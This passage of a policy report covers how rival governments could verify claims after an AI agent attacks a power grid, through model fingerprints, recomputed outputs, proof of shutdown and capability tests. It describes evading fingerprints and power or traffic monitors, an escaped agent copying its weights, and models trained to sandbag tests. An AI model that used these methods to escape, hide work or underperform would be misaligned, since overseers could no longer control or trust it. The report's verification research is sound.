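A developer can also prepare a model in advance by training it to give an odd answer to each of several secret questions, then later put those questions to a suspect model. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Without a doubt". To choose the answer to a question, they join it to all ten questions and the whole list, hash the result, and use the last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, as the answer's position in the list. Changing one question would therefore change the answers assigned to all of them.

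How many of the ten answers should a suspect have to get right? If the chance of an accidental match is *p* for each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of at least two accidental matches in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

The first subtraction removes the case with no matches, and the second removes the ten ways of getting exactly one. Russinovich and colleagues measured match rates below 1 in 1,000 in unmarked models, so they set *p* at 0.001. The formula then gives 0.0000448, or about 1 in 22,000. The second column of figures below uses 1 in 256, the rate for a model that picks at random from the list.

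| Correct answers required | False match if *p* = 1/1,000 | False match if *p* = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 26 |
| At least 2 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 143,000 |
| All 10 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁴ |

These odds depend on the questions being independent. If an unmarked model tends to begin every reply with "Sure", and "Sure" is the planted answer to three questions, it could get all three right. Investigators who test many models will also find more accidental matches. With a threshold of two, testing 1,000 unmarked models gives about a 4% chance of at least one false accusation.

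A threshold of two matches is also too low for rivals because a dishonest accuser could keep inventing sets of ten questions, working out the assigned answers and trying them on an innocent model until one set gave two matches. This would take about 22,000 sets on average, which is not many for a computer. The receiver should demand more matches and count only questions that the accuser committed to before the suspect model existed.

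Planted answers survive ordinary changes to a model fairly well. In tests on four models with up to 13 billion weights, Russinovich and colleagues found that quantisation to eight bits weakened the fingerprint by less than 2.5%. After fine-tuning on medical conversations and other data, a checker usually needed a few attempts to get two correct answers, but the worst case took 270 attempts. *ForgetMark* (2026), which marks a model by making it forget selected answers, identified every marked model and still worked after moderate fine-tuning. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their marks after fine-tuning on two datasets.

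Fingerprinting works much less well against someone who is trying to avoid identification. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) tested ten published schemes against a hostile host who holds a stolen model, answers questions from the public, and tries to defeat the fingerprint while keeping the model useful. Between 94% and 100% of the fingerprint checks failed for nine of the schemes, including the ten-question scheme, and 65% failed for the tenth. Failing to find a fingerprint is therefore almost no evidence that a model wasn't involved. The method is more promising for identifying an agent that escaped by accident, or a model used by criminals who never thought to look for a fingerprint.

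Once the developer has asked a secret question, it has to assume the question is public, so it needs a large supply. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 questions in an eight-billion-weight version of Llama without significantly reducing its performance. When they planted 8,192, over 60% survived fine-tuning. A supply that large also lets a developer put different questions in each copy. If it gives the model to three cloud companies and a stolen copy turns up, it can tell from the answers which company's copy leaked.

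### Framing another country

Someone who learns the secret questions and answers can train them into a different model. A third country could do this and attack the grid operator with that model, so that investigators would find an innocent company's fingerprint. The hash in the ten-question scheme does not prevent this, because the forger copies real pairs rather than inventing new ones. Protection depends on keeping the pairs secret, and each check exposes some of them.

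A fingerprint can also pass from one model to another without forgery. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a fingerprint made by planting a behaviour that covers a whole subject area. The behaviour passed into a new model trained on the marked model's answers, even when only 5% of those answers concerned that subject. This helps a developer detect copying, but it means a fingerprint in the attacking model does not prove anyone stole the weights.

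Evidence from a model's weights is harder to fake, because the easiest way to make a model with closely matching weights is to start from the real ones. But a country could frame a rival without faking this evidence, by using a model that the rival's companies have released publicly. Every identity test would then correctly identify the model, but an accusation against the rival based on that result would be false.

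### Recomputing an output

If the sender has kept a transcript, the receiver can ask whether the model wrote it. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest result. A starting number, the *seed*, determines the noise. A checker with the weights, prompt, output and seed can repeat the calculation and see whether each token in the transcript had the highest score after the noise was added.

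Even an honest rerun of a model rarely reproduces its output exactly, because chips round their results and add numbers in different orders. For example, if a chip that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1000, it rounds the result back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model with the same input and seed can give different outputs on different chips, so a test that requires identical outputs could reject honest work.

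*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) allows for rounding differences by measuring how far each token in the transcript scores below the top-scoring token when a checker repeats the step. Suppose the transcript contains "delete", which scores 7.29, while the top-scoring token, "remove", scores 7.31. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02. If the top-scoring token were instead "list", at 11.40, the gap would be 4.11, and the checker would suspect another model or an altered transcript. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several types of chip, which show how much difference to tolerate.

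In tests on three open models with up to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a model from its own four-bit version almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text. A completely different model should be easier to detect. The method struggled to detect the smallest change, a slight increase in randomness, when the largest model ran on one type of chip and the checker used another. Without the seed, a checker can use the text's probability instead, but detecting some changes this way takes five to ten times as much text.

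Checkers may not need a tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the operator records five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips handled together at each step. With these records, Cankaya's software used only ordinary processors to reproduce, down to the last bit, a small model's calculations on several Nvidia chips. That could help Chinese inspectors, who may be unable to buy the same American chips. The operator can also store a hash of one internal result from late in the calculation for the checker to recompute. The software covers only Nvidia chips so far, and a few programs still add numbers in an unpredictable order.

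In a crisis, recomputation is most valuable for checking whether the prompt has been altered. Suppose a guilty government deletes the sentence "break into the grid operator" from the agent's instructions and leaves the rest of the transcript alone. When the checker runs the model on the edited transcript, the model's most likely words should often differ from the recorded ones, especially where the agent first turns towards the operator's network. The deletion might leave little trace later on, so the checker should look most closely at the points where the agent chose a target.

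A government could instead run the model again with innocent instructions and present the new transcript, which would pass. But it would still have to reproduce the commands in the victim's log, which it has not seen in full. The sender should also have committed to the weights and seed before the attack. Otherwise it could train a special version that attacks without being told to, or try many seeds until one gave a convenient result. Karvonen and colleagues point out that stored internal results show only that a model could have processed a text, so a forger could write the text by hand and run the model over it afterwards. Checking the tokens against a fixed seed mostly prevents this.

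The checker needs the model's weights, which is the main obstacle when the states are rivals. Inspectors could run the test on the sender's premises and take away only the result, if they trusted the machine it ran on. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the visit but is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 23 days to prepare commitments and 18 more to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. Later systems may be faster, but such a proof should be left for the investigation rather than included in the first night's messages. "Showing that a system has been stopped" covers the wider task of recomputing samples of a data centre's whole workload.

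### What the checks reveal, and what a register adds

| Check | What the receiver needs | What the sender gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The suspect file and a registered hash | That this version exists |
| Weight similarity | Both models, or the suspect copy and a fingerprint made earlier | The whole model in the first case, very little in the second |
| Comparing answers | Permission to question both models | Some of what the model knows and can do |
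| Planted answers | The secret questions and access to the suspect | Questions that it cannot safely use again |
| Recomputing an output | The weights, transcript, seed and settings | Everything, unless the test stays on its premises |

If a state lets a rival question its model, the number and length of the answers need a firm limit. A rival learns almost nothing from ten one-word answers, but it could train its own model on a hundred thousand long ones. A neutral intermediary could ask the agreed questions and report only how many answers matched.

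Most of these checks work better if the developer recorded something before the incident, which is the argument for a shared register of models. If that register were an open list of hashes, however, it would expose information about a company's work. If a company added four hashes in January and nineteen in March, a rival would learn that its development had sped up and could look for the cause. Listing hashes of public models would be worse, because the rival could hash every open model, search the list for matches, and find out which ones the company was using.

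The hash tree from the previous section, with its random numbers and dummy records, solves both problems. The company sends only a new root each week. After an incident, it can open the entry for one model and prove that it registered that version in January. But the company could leave some models unregistered, so a missing entry proves little.

The United States and Russia kept a similar register for weapons under the New START treaty of 2010. Each long-range missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, usually a serial number. The two sides listed the identifiers in a shared database and notified each other when a missile moved, and inspectors could read the number on the missile itself. Unlike a missile's identifier, which stays the same through years of maintenance, a model's hash changes with every update. All copies of a model also share the same hash, so a register can show which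 version someone ran but not how many copies exist. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Without inspections, each side had to trust the other's list of identifiers. A register of models would have the same weakness until someone could compute a hash on the other side's machines.

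## Showing that a system has been stopped

On the morning after the attack, the grid operator can see that the traffic ended at 05:40, but its government also wants to know whether the agent could start again. The sender might claim that it has halted the run that attacked the grid, that the model is offline everywhere, or that the data centre is not training something new. A halted run may be enough to justify unblocking the company's addresses, but the receiver needs to know whether another copy exists before it stands down its emergency teams. New training matters more in the following weeks, especially if the two governments have agreed on a pause.

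### A large cluster and a single copy

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, draws 140 megawatts at about 1.4 kilowatts each. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling equipment must remove from the building. If the company cuts the power, a rival can detect the drop in heat from space.

The agent doesn't need the whole cluster, though. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and can run on a single large server. Eight accelerators in such a server would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The company could switch off its site in full view of the rival's satellites while a copy of the agent kept running in a rented rack in another city.

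A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte in just over 13 minutes. The agent was loose for nearly four hours, so it had plenty of time to make that copy if it could reach its own weights. No sensor outside a building can show that every copy has stopped, but the available evidence supports narrower claims about particular machines, sites and connections.

The times below are rough estimates.

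| Evidence | Time to a result | Needed before the crisis | The most it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's own traffic records | Minutes | Nothing at the site | The attack is no longer reaching the receiver |
| Chip attestation | Minutes | Suitable chips, already set up | The listed chips are running the stated software |
| Sealed power meter | Seconds for a shutdown, up to a day for hidden training | A meter on every supply | The site is off, or its power shows no sign of training |
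| Limits on network traffic | Minutes | Limits and counters on the links | Separate groups of servers are not training together |
| Grid operator's figures | Minutes to hours | Access to the figures | A large site's demand has fallen |
| Satellite and thermal images | Hours to days | Nothing at the site | A large site has gone cold |
| Inspectors and memory wipes | A day or more | Permission to enter | Particular machines are off, or no longer hold the model |
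| Recomputed samples | Hours to weeks | Network taps, stored records and a secure room | The sampled work was what the operator declared |

### Evidence that needs nothing installed

Satellites are the obvious source of evidence for a receiving state that has no access to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-type chips. The main feature that distinguishes a data centre is its cooling equipment, which below that limit becomes harder to tell from an ordinary building's. Thermal images also require a satellite overhead and a clear sky. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to stronger evidence.

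An image can also fail to show a real halt. If the company stops one job and gives the chips to paying customers, the site stays as hot as before. A government that wants its rival to see a shutdown may therefore have to switch off far more chips than the agent was using. If each accelerator could earn $3 an hour, idling a cluster of 100,000 would cost $7.2 million a day in lost revenue.

Grid figures are faster, but the sender's utility normally holds them, so the receiver has to trust that utility. The figures may also miss a site that generates its own power.

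Inspectors can get much closer. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections, in which visitors count chips and set up cameras, could begin immediately if the host country allowed them. In the grid case, engineers already posted to the receiver's embassy might reach the data centre the same day. They could compare serial numbers with the sender's list, watch staff disconnect the machines, and leave a camera behind. They would also learn how many chips the hall holds and how the company connects them. A single visit is easier to accept than the permanent inspectorate that Washington has ruled out, but officials would still have to agree on who could enter and what they could bring.

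A machine that is off may still have the model on its disks. Inspectors could test for this with a *memory wipe*, which works by leaving no room for the model:

1. The inspectors fill all the machine's memory and storage with random data.
2. They ask for the contents of randomly chosen positions and time the answers.
3. If the machine has kept the model, it has had to discard some of the random data and cannot answer every question.

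Suppose a state secretly keeps a one-terabyte model on a server that can hold two terabytes. The server then has room for only half the random data, so each question has an even chance of exposing the gap. The chance of passing 20 questions is about one in a million. Timing the answers guards against a second machine supplying the missing data, but disconnecting the server is more reliable.

The test is slow because wiping disks takes a long time. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post on early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo, estimates that wiping a GB200 system takes about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without permanent storage. But a copy on the disks would survive a power cut. Investigators should save the logs before the wipe, since it destroys evidence they need to match against the victim's records.

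### What a chip can attest

Attestation is the fastest evidence from inside the site. The receiver sends the chip a new random number. The chip combines this number with a hash of its loaded software and signs the result with a private key that its manufacturer installed. The random number prevents the sender from reusing a statement that the chip signed earlier.

FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that some chips can already attest that their code is unaltered and that they have loaded the expected model. The same features might protect the tests described in "Test results that show what a model can do".

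The receiver still has to trust whoever made the chip and managed its keys, which would be hard for Beijing if the manufacturer is American. Protection is usually limited against an attacker who can physically open the machine, and the suspected state would have that access because it owns the building. The summary adds that current versions are impractical for large-scale use of the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It concludes that attestation alone is unlikely to be enough against a state.

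Attestation also covers only the chips that have been listed. Even if all 100,000 accelerators at a site signed statements about themselves, those statements would not show what a server elsewhere was doing. Some proposals would have chips attest their location too, by timing their replies to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state that extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

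### Reading a site's power

A power meter outside the operator's control does not depend on the chips reporting accurately. A reading of zero is the clearest, because the machines cannot run anything if every supply is off, including generators and batteries. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt.

If a site stays on, it is harder to judge what it is running. Large training runs proceed in steps, usually about one a second. In each step, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. The site's power use therefore rises and falls in a regular pattern that *inference*, which means running a finished model, usually lacks.

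*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter could pick up this rhythm. The speed of a run drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the rhythm. The paper used a method from sonar that splits a recording into short frames and finds the most plausible path of a drifting rhythm through them. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, and the meter needed to take only two readings a second.

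The threshold gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows, which would mean about three a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the windows over a day, which cut false alarms to about one innocent site in 1,000.

They then tried eight ways of disguising training. Only large variations in the amount of work per step often defeated the method, hiding up to 73% of five-minute windows. Even then, a day of monitoring caught 87% of runs, so a state could still hide a run but would face a high risk of discovery. In a small experiment, training this way also took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

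These results come from a model of a data centre's power use, not from measurements at a real one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had objected in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and that other heavy computing could look the same. The October simulations supply such rates, but a scientific program with a regular cycle or a large batch of inference could still set off the alarm. The two governments would need a way to investigate alarms without starting with an accusation.

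A sensor closer to the chip does better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power cable of a single H200 accelerator. A detector trained on the current drawn during idling and inference flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes in which the operator hid training between inference jobs, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

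The weak point is the recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that the detector can learn to accept training if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 legitimate ones made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, and it raised no alarm on permitted work. The receiver's engineers should therefore choose and supervise the work during the recording, or the meter could give false reassurance for years.

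### How much work a power reading can hide

A meter measures energy, but a government that wants to rule out hidden work needs to know how many calculations the chips performed. The two are only loosely related, because the energy per calculation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on the hidden work. In simplified notation it is

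hidden work ≤ [(*a* − *b*) × *D* + *u*] / *h*

where *D* is the declared work, *a* and *b* are the most and least energy that a unit of it could take, *u* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *h* is the least energy that a unit of hidden work could take.

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, each taking 8 to 10 joules. The overheads are uncertain by 50 joules, and hidden work can take as little as 5 joules a unit. The total uncertainty is 2 × 100 + 50 = 250 joules, which is enough for 250/5 = 50 hidden units. The operator could therefore hide up to half as much work as it declared, provided the machine had time to do it.

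Measurements on A100 accelerators showed that, in the worst case, hidden work could reach 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. This upper limit is cautious, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could still hide work equal to at least 0.41 times declared capacity. Rerunning the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced the upper limit to 0.059 times declared capacity.

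In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a fraction of 0.059 equals the work of 5,900 accelerators, enough to run more than 700 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Even the best of these limits would help much more with a ban on large training runs than with an escaped agent. By the same formula, a shutdown is easier to check than a promise to do only approved work, because only the overheads remain uncertain when the declared work is zero.

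### What network traffic can rule out

Training leaves an even clearer trace in the traffic between servers, because the groups of chips must keep exchanging updates, while copies of a finished model can answer questions without contacting each other. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype with two servers of two accelerators each. Traffic between the servers was about one gigabyte a second during training and 10 kilobytes a second during inference, a 100,000-fold difference.

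A limit of one megabyte a second between the servers therefore left room for inference but made the training runs impractically slow. Image generation came closest to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method in which the servers exchange results much less often. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and they judged that the limit was still effective. At one megabyte a second, though, sending 100 gigabytes takes only 28 hours, compared with 116 days for 10 terabytes. They regard further progress in such methods as the main threat to the idea.

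The limit also needs an exception for loading a model onto the servers, which briefly exceeds it. The prototype's counters ran on the operator's own machines, where a dishonest operator could change the readings, so a rival would want them on separate hardware.

These tests could support a promise not to train a new model, but they do little to show that the agent attacking the grid has stopped. Running an agent requires inference, which the limit deliberately allows.

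A limit on traffic *leaving* the data centre could help more. Some researchers have proposed such limits to stop thieves from copying weights, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic uses them. If the company had capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, the agent could have sent at most 13.8 gigabytes, or 1.4% of a one-terabyte model, between its escape at 01:50 and 05:40. Sending a complete copy would have taken more than 11 days. This may be the best evidence a sender could offer that no copy got out, as long as the receiver believes that the cap covered every link and that nobody carried a disk out.

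### Rerunning samples of the work

The checks described so far measure physical side effects of computing. A more ambitious design records the work itself and reruns samples of it. The fullest version is in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published in June 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours strict international limits on AI. The draft assumes that both states will try to cheat, the operator's state by hiding work and the verifying state by stealing secrets.

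1. Glass splitters copy the light in the fibre-optic cables that leave each group of servers. A simple device, the *network tap*, hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the rival.
2. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and recomputes the hashes to make sure the tap is not sending anything else.
3. The rival later picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
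4. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set reruns the work without telling its fastest and least trusted chips what answer to expect.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both governments receive it.

Both sides have to inspect only the simple optical parts, which contain no software, and neither has to trust the other's chips. The rival sees hashes and verdicts, while the weights and customers' data stay in the building.

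In a crisis, the rival could challenge records from the hours of the attack, because the operator committed to them at the time. It could also sample records from the hours since the supposed halt to check whether the servers were doing what the operator said. If the operator cannot produce the data, it fails the check. If rerunning the recorded computation gives a different result, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, so the two sides need an agreed way to find out which.

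Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks without a failure give 95% confidence that false records make up no more than 0.1% of the total. In the large cluster, 0.1% is the work of 100 accelerators, enough to run a dozen copies of the model. One copy on one server would account for 0.008% of the work. If that server produced records as often as the others, it would take about 37,000 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. That seems possible for a system meant to screen millions of jobs a day, so a single copy in a fully monitored hall might eventually be found.

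### How ready the designs are

Baker and colleagues propose a broader system of six largely separate layers, each of which could verify large-scale AI work. Three are technical layers that use chip features, network taps and physical sensors, and the other three rely on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. A state would have to corrupt several layers at once to cheat safely. But they designed the system for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it doesn't cover a single server running for a night.

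| | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two sides set up | Chip security features, network taps, sensors, and programmes for staff to report violations | Inspections and cameras first, and later a secure processor beside each chip | Network taps and a sealed room for reruns |
| Who builds it | Chip makers, plus makers of devices that both sides have vetted | Inspectors at first, then specialist hardware makers | Each side builds its own computers, mostly from existing parts |
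| What the rival sees | The results of confidential analysis, and what staff report | What inspectors see, and later whether chips did the declared work | Hashes and short verdicts |
| What remains unsolved | Untrusted chip suppliers, faked records and tamper-proof enclosures | Computers that both sides trust, and monitoring of every running copy | Hidden signals out of the building, safe installation and false alarms |
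| Estimated readiness | Staff-based layers soonest, while the technical ones need substantial research | Inspections at once, one add-on processor in under two years, most other methods in years | Meant for installation in weeks or months, but still a draft |

Checks that rely on staff deserve more attention in a crisis than their lack of technology suggests. If a manager restarted the agent in another building, meters at the first site would not show it, but an engineer who knew could report it. The usefulness of these checks depends on how many people know and whether they dare to speak, and both are hard to judge from abroad.

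The add-on processor in Scher and Thiergart's review would compare a chip's memory with the work the operator declared, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if opened. They also suggest confining the weights to one closely watched data centre, because finding every copy is so difficult once the weights have spread.

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on a complete system of this kind. Lucid, which builds verification equipment, proposes one in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, using two servers with 16 H100 accelerators in total. A government-funded research institute would choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results would be public even if the system failed. Lucid cites an assessment by Amodo which found that hostile testing of recomputation had not started, and that work on securing the rerun computers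 and safely installing taps was behind schedule. Lucid hopes to have a tested system within 18 months, but says that it would not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it to 100,000 accelerators.

To check a shutdown claim made through the channel they agreed on in September, Washington and Beijing would therefore rely mainly on satellites, the receiving state's own records, and visits by invitation. Power meters at a few large sites would be the easiest addition because they need no access to the chips.

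### What the sensors tell a rival

The same measurements reveal a lot about a country's AI capacity. A rival that reads 140 megawatts and knows the chip type can divide by 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator to get the number of chips. Months of readings would show when each training run began, how long it lasted and how often it broke down.

Anyone who measured the traffic from training an unreleased model could work out the model's size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that the updates for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, take 1.342 terabytes per training step at two bytes per parameter, so halving the number of bytes gives the number of parameters. They also estimate that inference traffic is about 1.4 megabytes a second for a busy group of 72 accelerators. A rival could use that traffic to work out how much text the company sells.

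A sensor can limit what it reveals by analyzing its readings on site and sending only an alarm, much like the missile sensor in the 1987 INF Treaty. The rival then has to trust a sealed device in the other country, so both sides should inspect the design and keep identical spares to take apart. In a crisis message, a yes or no answer to "Has this site drawn power since 05:40?" would be enough.

### Undeclared sites

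Even perfect monitoring of every declared data centre would miss the undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an attempt by Epoch AI, a research group, to map the world's AI chips from public sources. Epoch located sites holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million to their owners. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they could still miss a copy of an agent, which needs only eight chips.

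Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret buildings. This should work better for new chips than for the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as dangerous work requires fewer chips.

Even a very strict treaty would not rule out a hidden copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving inspectors continuing access to large data centres and banning groups of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips elsewhere. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so an unmonitored group within the limit could still hold the trillion-parameter model.

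In the grid case, the sender could therefore write, "We have switched off the 40 servers on this list. Your engineers may inspect them. Our limit on outgoing traffic would have prevented a full copy from leaving over the network, and we are still searching for other copies." It should avoid the broader claim that "the model is offline". The receiver can test some of the sender's claims within a day. Meanwhile, it should keep watching its own networks, because it is most likely to discover a surviving copy through another attack.

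## Test results that show what a model can do

If a copy of the agent may still be loose, the grid operator's government will want to know how much harm it could do. It needs a *capability indicator*, which is a measurement of what a model can do, such as a test score. Three decisions in a crisis may depend on one:

- How strong the defences need to be. If the agent can only guess passwords, changing them may be enough. If it can find unknown software flaws, the operator may have to disconnect its control systems from the internet.
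- How hard to search for an escaped or stolen model. Police in a dozen countries are unlikely to raid data centres over a model no better than those anyone can download.
- Whether a feared breakthrough has happened. Suppose a state's spies report that its rival has a model able to disable its military communications. The state may think it has to act before the rival uses the model, and the rival will want to show that no such model exists.

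Engineers and police need a lower limit on what a model can do, while a state that fears a breakthrough needs an upper limit on what any of its rival's systems can do. Tests are very bad at providing an upper limit.

### Five forms of evidence

The quickest indicator to send is a statement that a model has reached a certain threshold of ability, such as "This model can take over a company network without human help." Many developers already test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold, so the company may already have the result. But each company sets its own thresholds, and one may rate a risk "high" that another rates "moderate". Two governments that want to use such statements should agree on the wording before a crisis.

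A score on a public test is more precise and lets the receiver compare the model with others it knows. But the questions are online, often with the answers, so the model may have learned them in training. The receiver can avoid this by supplying its own questions, but a sender that runs the test will see them. Twenty questions about one make of grid controller, for example, would show the sender which equipment the receiver is worried about.

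Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that went into making the model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so regulators already use training computation as a measure. It is a poor guide to ability, because better methods get more out of the same computation and tools can add a lot of ability after training. But it can support a rough upper limit. A state whose chips could have performed only 10²⁵ operations in total has not trained a model with 10²⁷. The state receiving this information would still have to worry about chips at undeclared sites.

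| Form | How the receiver can check it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold statement | It has to trust the sender, unless a demonstration follows | One fact about one model |
| Score on a public test | It can repeat the test if the model is on sale | How the model compares with every other model tested |
| Score on the receiver's test | It knows the questions were new, but the sender ran the test | The score, and what the receiver fears |
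| Training computation | Partly, from power use and chip counts | The scale of the sender's AI programme |
| Joint test on a machine both sides accept | Fully, if it trusts the machine | As little as one yes or no |

Baker and colleagues point out that even if a state can verify that a model scores below some limit, it needs a separate analysis to know whether the limit addresses the danger. For example, a model could fail every question about chemical weapons and still be excellent at attacking power grids.

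### Why a failed test proves so little

If a model breaks into a test network, testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance *elicitation*. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because outsiders with more computing power or better tools may get more out of it.

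A model's test results can depend heavily on how many tokens testers let it process. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber ability by a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the best models was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours when the limit was below 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the difference between results at low and high limits may grow. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, as it can when attacking a computer. On a set of health questions, every model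 stopped improving within its usual limit.

Thorough tests are not very expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes AISI's joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Running 100 tasks with ten attempts each would therefore cost around $10,000, so a government can hardly say it couldn't afford a proper test. There can still be a legitimate reason for a low limit. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for its long-run trend because without it the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

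A sender that reports a score should therefore also report the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts, and whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. Otherwise, the sender could honestly describe the agent that attacked the grid with either "2 hours" or "14 hours", and the operator would plan very different defences for each.

### Models that fail on purpose

A developer that wants its model to look harmless can train it to fail tests. Researchers call this *sandbagging*, a term that also covers a model that hides its ability without being trained to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers could detect it. One team prepared five versions of the open model Llama-3.3-70B and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally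 but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that were meant to arouse suspicion.

The testers had the models' weights and 160 hours of work, but at first could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. The most effective way to hide sandbagging was to train a model to imitate a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. In a second phase, the testers could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

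Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at showing which models were sandbagging. After further training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models returned to full performance. Some honest models improved too, so the testers still struggled to tell them apart. This matters less to a government sizing its defences, which needs to know what the model can do and can leave the question of sandbagging for later. A rival should therefore ask for the model to be trained on a few correct examples before the test. The examples have to come from the same kind of test, since training on other tasks did not restore the hidden ability.

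Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to uncover than one a model hides for its own reasons. Their tests had clear right answers, whereas an attack on a power grid can take many routes.

More simply, a sender can submit a weaker model. After an attack, the receiver can check for this by having the tested model recompute part of the agent's transcript. The result should not match if the wrong model is on the machine. If the receiver fears a secret breakthrough instead, there is no transcript to compare with, and the sender may never mention the dangerous model.

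If the rival chooses which model to submit, a failed test is only weak evidence that it has not made the breakthrough. Suppose, using invented figures, that the receiver thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has made the breakthrough. The submitted model would fail the test in 99% of cases without a breakthrough. It would also fail in 95% of cases with one, because the rival would submit something weaker. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the receiver's estimate only from 30% to 29%. If inspectors could choose a model from those running on the rival's machines and train it before the test, the rival might hide a breakthrough only half the time, and a failure would lower the estimate to 18%.

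### The margin of error

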